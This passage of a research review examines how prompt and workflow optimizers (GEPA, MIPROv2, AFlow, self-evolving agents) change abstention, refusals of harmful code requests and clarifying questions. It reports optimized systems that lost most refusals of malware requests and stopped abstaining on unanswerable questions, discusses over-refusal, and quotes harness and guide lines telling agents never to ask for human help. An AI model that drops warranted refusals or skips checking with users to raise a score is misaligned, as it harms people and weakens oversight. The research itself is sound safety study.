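| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Maine | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | Oregon | 1/3 |

Suppose both prompts complete the two ordinary bookings, so the careful prompt's only advantage is that it asks a question about the Portland request. If the hasty prompt guesses Maine, both score 0 on that request. Since 0 is then the highest score achieved, both count as best on that task, and neither dominates the other. The careful prompt has an even chance of selection, the same as if it had booked the wrong flight. If the hasty prompt guesses Oregon, it scores higher on the Portland request and dominates the careful prompt, which GEPA then removes.

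The hasty and careful prompts both score 0 on Portland, but if the hasty one also completes a flight booking that the careful one misses, it dominates the careful one. The careful prompt avoids being dominated only if it does better on another task, such as a hotel booking that the hasty one gets wrong. Because GEPA keeps the recorded scores, a dominated prompt can never become a parent again. GEPA also cannot return it at the end, because its average score is lower than that of the prompt that dominates it.

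Ties at zero make the choice of parent more even. Suppose one surviving prompt is best on 10 tasks and another on 40, so their chances of being chosen are 20% and 80%. If no prompt scores above zero on another 20 tasks, both tie for best on all 20, and their chances become 33% and 67%. That could help a careful prompt, but it would equally help one that failed those tasks through incompetence.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested a version that always uses the best overall candidate as the parent. With Qwen3 8B, its average score over four benchmarks was 6.4 points lower than GEPA's. It would also be worse for the careful prompt, which would stop being used as a parent as soon as another prompt had a higher average.

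An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that share an ancestor. If only one candidate's prompt for a given part of the pipeline differs from the ancestor's, Merge takes that changed prompt. The changed prompt could therefore replace a deferral rule that the other candidate still had, even if the candidate with the change scored higher because of a different part of the pipeline.

### Many candidates and small development sets

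A longer search is more likely to produce a prompt that bans questions. DSPy's lightest GEPA setting tries about six candidates, while Shi and colleagues allowed the older optimizers in their comparison about 300 each. If, for illustration, each new candidate had an independent 2% chance of containing such a ban, the chance that at least one did would be 11% with six candidates and more than 99% with 300.

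Testing more candidates also makes a lucky high score more likely. If several prompts would all solve 75% of tasks in the long run, each one's score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best score among six prompts would be about 5 points too high, and the best among 300 about 12 points too high. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated and the inflation should be smaller. Even so, if only one or two tasks in the development set warrant deferral, chance may easily affect a prompt's score more than any gain from guessing on those tasks. Two runs of the same optimizer could then differ in whether they keep the deferral rule.

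However, luck affects the score for guessing but not for asking. On the 12 ambiguous tasks from the earlier example, asking always scores 0, while guessing gets 5 right on average. If 20 prompts each lead to independent guesses, the luckiest gets about 8 right, and the optimizer will tend to choose that one. On 12 new tasks of the same kind, that prompt would get about 5 right. The advantage from luck is smaller if the task model has a fixed habit, such as always choosing Oregon, because all 20 prompts then produce the same guesses.

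GEPA's test on three tasks is especially noisy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini at a temperature of 1.0, which makes outputs vary from run to run. If the old and new prompts each had an independent 75% chance of success on every task, the new prompt would beat the old one about 31% of the time despite being no better. A rewrite that drops or adds a deferral rule could therefore enter the pool by luck. The selection set, which had 300 tasks in three of their benchmarks and 111 in the fourth, then gives a steadier measure.

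A good score on the development set does not guarantee a better system. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, GEPA with Merge returned prompts that scored 28.23 on the test set, while the unoptimized prompts scored 36.90. The test set used types of constraint that were missing from the development set, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Deferral wording in published prompts

Yang and colleagues list the best GSM8K instruction from each of four proposer models. The top one tells the task model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and it raised accuracy from 34.0% with no instruction to 80.2%. None of the four mentions refusing, abstaining or asking a question, which is unsurprising because the mathematics problems all have an answer.

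Agrawal and colleagues print prompts from both GEPA and MIPROv2 for four benchmarks and two task models. None of these prompts forbids the model to refuse or to ask the user a question, but several lines could affect deferral, some by encouraging it and others by discouraging it.

The clearest examples are the GEPA prompts for HotpotQA. With GPT-4.1 mini, the prompt for the final answer tells the model to "incorporate trusted knowledge from your training" if the summaries are incomplete, which would discourage abstention, but also to "state uncertainty when appropriate". With Qwen3 8B, the prompt for the first summary tells the model to state explicitly when information is missing, while the prompt for the second includes the heading "Infer or Generalize When Necessary". A first summary that flags a gap can improve the next search, which may be why the search for prompts kept that instruction.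 The second summary comes just before the final answer, where a gap is more likely to lower the score.

A GEPA prompt for IFBench comes closest to restricting refusals. It instructs the model to answer sensitive or potentially harmful questions responsibly, with "disclaimers or refusals if instructed". Read literally, this allows a refusal only if the user has asked for one. The prompt also rules out apologies and commentary that the query does not call for, which could discourage clarifying questions. But it also instructs the model to respect ethical guidelines, so its effect on refusals is unclear without a test.

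MIPROv2's IFBench prompts for Qwen3 8B contain cautious wording that the seed prompts lacked. One includes instructions to give "ethically compliant responses" and avoid unverified claims. IFBench scores compliance with output constraints, so it gives no obvious reward for these additions. The proposer may have added them by default, and they remained because they did not lower the score enough for the search to reject the prompts.

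The seed prompts were short instructions such as "Respond to the query", and none contained a rule about when to refuse, abstain or ask. The published prompts can therefore show what the optimizers added, but not whether the optimizers would have removed a deferral rule that a developer had written.

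## What optimizers did to abstention in tests

Han and Kim gave three optimizers a seed prompt that contained an abstention rule, then checked whether the model still followed the rule under the optimized prompts. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures, statistical tests and stopping rules before the main runs. The preregistration is a tagged version of their own code repository, not an entry in an outside registry.

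### A rule that could not earn points

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad each ran three times on each of three tasks. Two of the tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 (which asks questions about short passages), involved abstention. The third, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. For the two question-answering tasks, the seed prompt told the model to respond with only a single JSON object, keep the answer to 20 words, and answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the context held too little information. On HotpotQA it also asked for citations. The score was exact match with the reference answer. The optimizers could rewrite the whole prompt but could not add worked examples, so the filter that keeps deferrals out of bootstrapped examples had no effect.

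Every question in the training and development sets had an answer, so the abstention rule could never raise a prompt's score during the search, and it could lower the score if the model abstained needlessly. In the test sets, 150 of the 450 HotpotQA questions and 200 of the 400 SQuAD 2.0 questions were unanswerable. Han and Kim made the unanswerable HotpotQA questions by deleting the paragraphs that contained the evidence. A program, not a model judge, checked each response against each rule.

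The table gives the HotpotQA results, averaged over three runs per optimizer. The cap is the maximum length of a response.

| Measure | Cap (tokens) | Seed prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |
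| Responses with no readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The main runs, which used the 200-token cap, produced results that look like the predicted loss. Exact match at least doubled under every optimizer, while abstention fell by 31 to 67 percentage points. Random variation between runs can't explain this, since rerunning the seed prompt produced new violations of any rule on at most 0.7% of items.

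The preregistered test gave a less clear result on abstention. It pooled HotpotQA with SQuAD 2.0 and divided by all test items, including answerable ones that didn't call for abstention. GEPA's 57-point drop on the unanswerable HotpotQA questions becomes 19 points over all 450 HotpotQA questions and about 8 points after pooling, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The intervals for the other two optimizers also include zero. The hypothesis that optimizers break unscored rules passed its test because of the results on citations and answer length.

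### Answers cut off at 200 tokens

After the main runs, Han and Kim noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. The optimized prompts often led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, even though they still included the instruction to output only the object. The model often reached the 200-token limit before it got to the answer. Under the preregistered rules, a response without a readable object violated every content requirement, so a response cut off mid-reasoning counted as a failure to abstain.

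All 1,629 unreadable responses on the two question-answering tasks were exactly 200 tokens long, which is hard to explain unless a token limit cut them off. This evidence is indirect because the stored records don't include the reason each response ended.

Han and Kim then reran the same HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Every response ended normally, and abstention returned to between 87.8% and 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for the seed prompt. The largest remaining fall was 1.5 points, or about two questions in 150. Exact match also rose further, because the higher cap let the model finish answers that had previously been cut off. Han and Kim did not preregister these analyses or report significance tests for them.

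The cap also seems to have cut off responses to unanswerable questions more often than others. GEPA's prompts left 27.5% of all responses without a readable answer, but abstention dropped by 57 points. If nearly all the missing abstentions were truncated responses, the cap cut off about 57% of responses to unanswerable questions and only about 13% of the rest. The model may reason for longer when looking for evidence that isn't there. The development set had no unanswerable questions, so a smaller share of responses would have been cut off during the search.

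A developer who deploys these prompts with a tight output limit would still lose most of the abstentions. But the user would receive unfinished reasoning instead of the confident guess that a completion score rewards.

On SQuAD 2.0, the cap didn't cut off any answers, and abstention improved. The optimizers reduced abstention violations by 2.0 to 5.7 points over all 400 items, or 4 to 11 points on the 200 unanswerable questions. Exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780 in the same runs. Han and Kim counted abstentions only on unanswerable questions, so their results don't show whether needless abstentions also changed.

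### Why abstention may have survived

Han and Kim conclude that their results do not support the broad hypothesis that optimizing for one score erodes the requirements that score leaves out. They hardly tested the narrower claim that a completion score rewards guessing on questions that warrant deferral, because their development sets contained no such questions.

Other features of the study probably helped. The optimizers almost always left the wording of the rule in the prompt. The task model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is capable enough to follow one short rule inside a longer set of instructions. The search was also small, with at most 500 calls to the task model and between 1 and 10 distinct prompts per run, which left few chances to find a prompt that discouraged abstention. The study did not vary any of these features, so its results don't show which ones mattered.

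Han and Kim's test could also have missed a moderate loss. With only three runs per optimizer on each task, they estimate that the smallest net regression they could reliably detect was about 15 points. They used only one task model. They planned to repeat the test with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but did not do so.

### Reasoning and system prompts

Abstention survived a shift towards written reasoning, which is a little surprising because training a model to reason tends to reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, for instance because a detail is missing or the premise is false. Its main measure, abstention recall, corresponds to the warranted-deferral rate. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments agreed with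 human labels 88% of the time.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning training, because each pairs a reasoning model with the model from which its developers made it.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

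Both reasoning versions answered more questions correctly but abstained much less often when they should have abstained. The models often wrote that something was missing and then answered anyway. In one example, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall but wasn't given the ladder's length. It noted the missing length in its reasoning, tried several values, and picked one of the four options without a caveat. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes the same gap in reasoning models, which have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

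Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for clear-cut correct answers are partly responsible. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify, much as a completion score does. It lowered abstention, but only by one or two points averaged over all the datasets. Because this stage changed the model's weights, it is at most an analogy for prompt optimization.

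Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with a system prompt is closer to what an optimizer does. The prompt told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or made incorrect assumptions. Abstention recall rose for both standard and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so the models did not start abstaining much more where they should have answered. The researchers doubt that such a prompt fixes the models' underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Still, wording alone changed how often the models abstained, as it did in the SimpleQA experiments. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

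The HotpotQA results suggest that a model can reason before answering and still abstain when the prompt has an explicit rule for abstaining and the model has enough tokens to finish.

### Optimizers with small models

A weaker task model might lose the rule more easily. The nearest evidence is in *POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which ran three optimizers with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The same small model wrote the candidate prompts and carried out the tasks. The optimizers were OPRO; EvoPrompt, which mutates and recombines a population of prompts; and PromptWizard, which alternates between criticizing and rewriting prompts.

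All three optimizers lowered the models' scores. The 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 59.8% with EvoPrompt, 57.5% with OPRO and 48.8% with PromptWizard. The share of its answers that GPT-5 judged free of hallucination, averaged over three other benchmarks, fell from 44.5% to 43.6%, 42.7% and 41.3%, respectively. The larger model showed the same pattern.

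The optimized prompts may have increased hallucination by discouraging abstention, but Shim and colleagues report no abstention rate, and other explanations fit as well. The optimized prompts added roughly 2,800 to 4,200 tokens of instructions, which could confuse a small model. Responses were capped at 512 tokens, and given the HotpotQA results, that cap is an obvious possible cause of some of the lost accuracy. With 500 questions per benchmark, the smaller falls in the hallucination measure could also be due to chance. The study is a good reason not to assume that results from a capable model carry over to a small one, but it provides little evidence about abstention.

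### Development sets made of unanswerable questions

Abstention collapsed when the development set consisted of questions that warranted it and the score counted it as failure. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) ran MIPROv2 and GEPA as baselines in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, a study of how to help users write better-specified requests. Two of their question sets, GSM8K-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain, come from *AbstentionBench* and contain mathematics problems stripped of everything except the final question. For example, the model might be asked how many apples are left without being told how many there were. The reference answers still come from the complete problems, so every abstention scores zero.

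The table shows the abstention rate on held-out questions of the same kind, with accuracy in brackets.

| Task model and question set | Unoptimized | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K-Abstain | 94.6% (1.1%) | 49.3% (4.2%) | 15.8% (1.2%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Math-Abstain | 57.4% (24.8%) | 4.9% (45.5%) | 0.0% (42.6%) |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K-Abstain | 62.3% (4.8%) | 0.0% (9.4%) | 11.9% (9.9%) |
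| Qwen3 32B, MMLU-Math-Abstain | 22.8% (43.6%) | 2.2% (50.5%) | 3.0% (51.5%) |

Under GEPA, GPT-4.1-mini stopped abstaining altogether on the MMLU questions and gained 18 points of accuracy. If that gain came entirely from questions it used to decline, about 31% of its new guesses were right, which is not much better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

GSM8K answers are numbers, so guessing hardly ever works. GEPA's prompt still led GPT-4.1-mini to attempt about 720 more of the 913 test questions, which added roughly one correct answer. The development set had 150 questions, so one or two lucky guesses might have been enough to put such a prompt ahead. The model solved about 96% of the problems when they were complete, so asking for the missing facts would have been far more useful than guessing, but asking earned no credit.

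Richter and colleagues also tested medical questions and incomplete programming tasks. Abstention on these was already rare or absent before optimization (at most 7.4%), so the optimizers had little to remove. Still, a GEPA prompt from the programming tasks shows the same tendency, since it includes an instruction to infer the most likely intended behaviour when the description is ambiguous.

These results and those of Han and Kim are consistent with how a completion score works. Abstention survived where guessing on unanswerable questions earned nothing during the search, and it collapsed where guessing was the only way to score. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the studies used different task models and searches of different sizes. In the mathematics tests, the unoptimized baseline was just the question, so the optimizers overrode the model's own tendency to decline, whereas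 Claude Haiku 4.5 had a written rule to follow. A development set in which every question lacks essential information is also an extreme case. Most real sets probably fall between the two, with a few such questions among many ordinary ones.

Changing the reference answers can increase abstention. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used MIPROv2 to adapt the prompt of a commercial customer-support system to a new model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The correct answer was "I don't know" in half of their training examples. They tried two scores, one based on word overlap with the reference and the other on a model's judgment of correctness. On the company's own test questions, the rate of "I don't know" rose from 2.1% to 7.5% with the word-overlap score and 6.4% with the model-judged score. On HotpotQA, it rose from 4.0% to 7.5% and 6.5%, respectively.

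Casey and colleagues consider the change on the company's questions an improvement, because the system made fewer errors by declining more often. On HotpotQA, the extra abstentions brought no clear gain in correctness. The numbers are small; the HotpotQA increase was five to seven questions out of 200. Two prompts that the team edited by hand also raised the abstention rate on the company's questions, to 7.4% and 6.4%, so the training examples may not explain the whole rise.

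## What optimization for coding success did to refusals of harmful requests

The question-answering tests covered abstention but not refusals of harmful requests. Some of the clearest evidence on those refusals comes from AFlow, an optimizer that rewrites a whole workflow, meaning the program that controls when to call the model, which prompts to use and what to do with the answers. AFlow treats the workflow as code and explores variants with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on the branches that have scored well so far.

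### A coding workflow before and after optimization

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the task model. The search started from a workflow with a single answer-generating step and ran for 20 iterations. The best workflow raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%.

They then gave the initial and optimized workflows the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, which ask for malicious code such as botnets, rootkits and ransomware. GPT-4o graded each response from 0 to 10. A response got 0 if it clearly declined and contained no code, and only those responses counted as refusals. The table converts the published percentages into counts. Its last column shows a repair they tried afterwards.

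| Response | Initial workflow | Optimized workflow | Optimized, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) | 21 (13.1%) |
| Harmful completion | 87 (54.4%) | 133 (83.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |
| Neither | 15 (9.4%) | 18 (11.3%) | 15 (9.4%) |

The drop from 58 refusals to 9 is far too large to be sampling noise. But it comes from a single optimized workflow, and another run of AFlow might have produced a different workflow.

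HumanEval contains no requests that a model should refuse, so the score never rewarded compliance with a harmful request, and the refusals disappeared as a side effect. Abstention persisted under similar conditions in Han and Kim's study, but their prompts contained a written rule about when to abstain, and their optimizers could not add steps to the program. In the RedCode-Gen test, Qwen was told only that it was a helpful code generator, so its refusals depended on its training.

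### How three answers can remove a refusal

The optimized workflow generates three answers independently. An ensemble step then calls the same model again to pick one. Shao and colleagues blame this step for the loss of safety, because it can favor a more detailed answer that is also more dangerous.

The paper's example is a request for a function that makes a botnet send spam. Two of the three answers only printed a message as if they had contacted the botnet's control server, while the third opened a real connection and waited for commands. The ensemble step was supposed to pick "the most consistent solution". It chose the working version because that followed the function's description most closely, even though the other two answers resembled each other more.

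All three answers in this example complied, so it shows how selection can make harmful code worse but not how it can reduce refusals. The drop in refusals seems to have mattered more. It accounts for nearly all of the 46 extra harmful completions, since the share of harmful completions among responses that were not refusals rose only from 85% to 88%.

The ensemble step could also have caused that drop. A refusal contains no code, so a model picking the best solution to a programming task may well not choose it. Suppose each answer has a 36.25% chance of being a refusal, as in the initial workflow. If the step picks a refusal only when all three answers refuse, the refusal rate falls to 0.3625³, or 4.8%. If it picks a refusal when at least two do, the rate falls to about 30%. The measured rate was 5.6%, close to the 4.8% expected if all three must refuse.

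However, that calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to be refused. If the model refuses some requests almost every time, all three answers will be refusals, and more than 4.8% will survive. At the test's temperature of 0.1, a model gives much the same answer on each attempt, so well over 5.6% should survive. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in the prompts that generate the answers. Refusal rates for the three separate answers would help settle this, but the paper reports only the rate for the whole workflow.

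The repair added one sentence to the ensemble step's prompt, telling the model to avoid choosing an unsafe or harmful solution. It recovered only 12 of the 49 lost refusals. One likely reason is that the step chooses among existing answers, and in the botnet example none of them was a refusal. Shao and colleagues also point out that developers have to notice the vulnerable step before adding such a sentence, and that they can't easily predict which steps a search will create. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which lets an agent rewrite the program that runs it, recommends keeping safeguards outside that program because the agent might remove them.

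This evidence comes from optimizing a pipeline, so it bears only indirectly on prompt wording. GEPA and MIPROv2 work on the steps a developer has already laid out, so neither could turn a single call into making three attempts and choosing among them. Still, the experiment suggests that a system can lose most of its refusals without any instruction that discourages them. The optimized workflow looked harmless to the researchers until they tested it.

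Extra structure around a model can also raise refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared agents for scientific work with the models inside them. One test used PAIR, an attack that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies or the attempts run out. GPT-5.2 refused 10% of 50 requests on its own and 40% as part of an agent called CACTUS, while successful attacks fell from 56% to 36%. The agents were already finished, so the comparison doesn't show how optimizing them for higher scores would affect refusals.

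### Lessons from ordinary tasks

Another experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* is closer to prompt optimization because it changed only the text in the model's context. Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B-Instruct. After three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, its solve rate rose from 46% to 60%. They then put the strategies and memories in the prompt, told the model it could learn from them, and tested it on RedCode-Gen.

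The model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) without the memories and 87 (54.4%) with them. Harmful completions rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses with the memories were neither refusals nor harmful completions, presumably because the code was irrelevant or incomplete. The fall in refusals therefore overstates how much working malware the agent produced, although a model that attempts a harmful request and fails may succeed on another try.

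The researchers next told the model to treat the memories as reference material and make its own decision. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, recovering 20 of the 72 refusals that had disappeared, and the agent still solved 60% of the coding problems. According to the appendix, they combined this instruction with warnings about safety in code generation, so the instruction may not account for the whole recovery.

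When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model from the AFlow experiment, was also given memories of HumanEval problems, its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. The starting rate was ten points higher than the same model's in the AFlow experiment, although both were measured without any optimization. The text around the request probably differed between the two setups. Refusal rates are evidently sensitive to such details, so a before-and-after comparison needs to hold them fixed.

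In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long prompt can weaken refusals regardless of its content. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, and then received harmful requests. With a fixed set of memories, harmful completions rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests web agents, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

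GPT-4o reached 51% in a version where the memory kept growing during use. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, almost the same as without memories. Results for the other models were similar, so the content of the memories mattered much more than their length.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call execution bias. The memories describe how to proceed and finish a task, but not when to stop. The worked examples that DSPy's optimizers collect from successful runs have the same gap. But when the researchers read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, they found that some agents had only become better at the task. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred because the memory corrected the format of the agent's output. Without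 the memory, these agents had failed at the harmful task rather than refused it.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. Across 21 combinations of agent and learning method, success on harmless tasks rose in 15 and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17. But they deliberately included malicious tasks among those the agents learned from, so the results are weaker evidence about optimization on ordinary work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes loss of safety as a possible result of selecting for usefulness, but explicitly does not claim that the two must conflict.

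### When fewer refusals would be an improvement

A developer might welcome fewer refusals, because models also refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The model replied that it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process". An optimizer that removed only such over-refusals would improve the system.

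This objection only partly applies to RedCode-Gen. All of its requests are for malicious code, so nearly any owner would have wanted the 49 refusals that the AFlow workflow lost. But it has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the workflow also stopped making needless refusals. Measuring both kinds of lost refusal requires pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones. For example, the function that makes a botnet send spam could be paired with one that sends a newsletter to subscribers.

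Suppose a system receives 100 such pairs. In this made-up example, three different changes leave the same total number of refusals.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Only needless refusals removed | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Only warranted refusals removed | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Refusals of both kinds removed | 45 | 15 | 60 |

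If refusals of both harmful and harmless requests fall, the prompt's owner has to decide whether 15 fewer needless refusals are worth 15 more harmful answers. The harmless requests in the test have to closely resemble the harmful ones. Ordinary programming problems rarely trigger a refusal, so a test that used them instead would miss most over-refusal.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful ones. One of their four benchmarks, XSTest, pairs safe and unsafe prompts with a similar structure. Another, OR-Bench, includes harmless requests that look dangerous. The two rates had almost no correlation across the models (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 41% of the harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had rates below 1% for both, which shows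 that a model can answer harmless requests and still reliably avoid harmful answers.

A comparison across models doesn't show what happens when a developer changes one model's prompt. The change may raise or lower refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. When Zhao and colleagues' agents learned from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, storing refusals in memory reduced harmful behavior but also led to over-refusal. Over-refusal is a greater risk if a search counts only blocked attacks. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) notes that a system can then appear safe by refusing everything.

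The choice of judge also affects the results. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models grade the same responses. The over-refusal rates they measured agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but the rates of harmful answers agreed much less (r = 0.36), mainly because of responses that mixed disclaimers with partial help. Refusal rates may therefore be more dependable, but they can't replace a count of harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, the agent DrugAgent refused 8.7% of harmful requests on average, yet attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time. Most of its responses neither openly refused nor gave the attacker what they wanted.

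The audit also included Qwen 2.5 72B, the model that AFlow used. It refused 0.3% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench and none on XSTest, so an optimizer seems to have had few needless refusals to remove, and the AFlow result is less likely to conceal a large improvement. The model gave no harmful answers on those two benchmarks, but it complied with more than half of the malware requests in RedCode-Gen before any optimization. Its behavior in general conversation is clearly a poor guide to its behavior on code, and it might also refuse legitimate security work more often than the audit suggests. Shao and colleagues did not test harmless counterparts to the malware requests, so it is unknown whether the optimized workflow became more useful to people who write security software.

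## Clarifying questions and requests for human input

A grader can score a refusal as soon as it appears, as GPT-4o did with the malware requests. A clarifying question is harder to score because its value depends on the reply, and many tests have nobody to answer.

Optimization is also more likely to affect clarifying questions than refusals because questions come up in ordinary work. AFlow's programming problems included nothing to refuse, but incomplete requests are harder to avoid. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found 112 SWE-bench issues that expert reviewers had rated as highly underspecified, for reasons such as a missing error message or an unclear description of the correct output. A development set of real requests will probably contain some like these, and on each of them, prompts that lead the model to ask are scored against prompts that lead it to guess.

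### Tests with nobody to answer

Unlike a test that scores only the first output, an agent test runs the agent in a loop, so the harness (the program that runs the test) has to return something when the agent writes to the user.

*Evaluation Harness*, part of the documentation for the open-source coding agent framework OpenHands, describes how to simulate a user's replies to an agent during evaluation. The system executes the agent's commands and returns the output. If the agent sends a message instead, for example to ask for clarification, the harness calls a function that supplies the simulated user's reply. The loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit.

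The OpenHands documentation includes a reply function from a SWE-bench evaluation. Whatever the agent writes, it gets much the same reply, which includes an instruction to continue with whatever approach it thinks suitable and the line "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP". After repeated messages, the reply also includes the option to give up by running the exit command. According to OpenHands, such a function keeps runs consistent and prevents the agent from getting stuck waiting for a person. Both reasons are sensible when no person is there. Developers write this function themselves, so other tests may use different replies. The example may also be old, since the sample configuration on the same page names a Claude model from October 2024.

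Benchmarks built on whole code repositories typically have the agent work alone or limit the user to sending messages, according to Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*.

A canned reply changes the value of a question. The table uses the earlier figures for the Portland request: a 50% chance of guessing right, a 95% chance of being right after an answer, and a penalty of 0.05 for an extra turn.

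| What the test does with a question | Expected score for asking | Expected score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it as the final output | 0 | 0.50 |
| Returns a fixed instruction to continue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Has a simulated user answer it | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The fixed reply contains no information about Portland, so the agent still has to guess, one turn later. If the metric doesn't penalize extra turns and the agent has plenty left, asking first scores the same as guessing immediately. Optimizing against this kind of harness therefore selects against questions much less than scoring the first output does, but it doesn't favor keeping them.

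The wording of the reply could still have an effect that the score doesn't have. GEPA gives its proposer model records of the runs. In this harness, those records would show the capitalized instruction after every question, and the proposer might copy it into the next prompt. This is a deduction from how the two programs work, not an observed result.

A refusal is also a message, so this harness would reply to it with the same instruction to continue. An agent can be right to repeat a refusal, but repeating a question brings it no closer to an answer.

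### What people wrote when they tuned prompts by hand

OpenAI's prompting guides contain instructions that people wrote while tuning agents, partly against task-completion benchmarks. As far as the guides indicate, no prompt optimizer was involved, so the instructions are evidence of which wording can raise a score, but not of what an automated search would produce. They also reflect the preferences of customers, who may dislike interruptions for reasons unrelated to any benchmark.

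OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* has three reminders for agents. The first tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's query, so that it doesn't hand back control too early. The second tells it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and the third tells it to plan before each tool call. Together they raised OpenAI's internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". OpenAI doesn't say whether this is in percentage points or a relative gain, or how much of it came from the first reminder. Any gain from the first reminder may have come from agents no longer stopping with the work half finished, rather than from agents asking fewer questions.

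The prompt behind OpenAI's best SWE-bench result goes further, telling the model that it already has everything it needs in the project folder and should solve the problem fully before coming back to the user. In a sample run, the model received a bug report containing little more than the word "Typerror". It replied that this was too vague to start debugging and described what it needed to find out, then began listing the files in the folder without asking the user anything. Searching first is reasonable when the folder may contain the answer, but an employee's travel history won't always show which Portland she means.

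OpenAI's guide also makes an exception for models that must always call a tool before responding. Such a model may invent the inputs it lacks, so the guide suggests adding a line that tells it to ask the user for missing information. A sample prompt for a telephone company's customer service includes that line and a rule to escalate to a human if the user asks for one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* addresses clarifying questions more explicitly. It offers developers who want fewer of them a block of instructions that includes the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The block also tells the model not to ask anyone to confirm or clarify its assumptions, "as you can always adjust later", and to document them for the user afterward. OpenAI reports no benchmark gain for this block. Its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* offers the same instructions as a remedy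 for a model that is "overly deferential".

The assumption that the agent can adjust later is false when it buys a non-refundable ticket. OpenAI allows for this by advising developers to set different uncertainty thresholds for different tools. A shopping agent should ask for clarification more readily before making a payment than before running a search, and a coding agent more readily before deleting a file than before searching one. A developer who copies only the block leaves out this advice.

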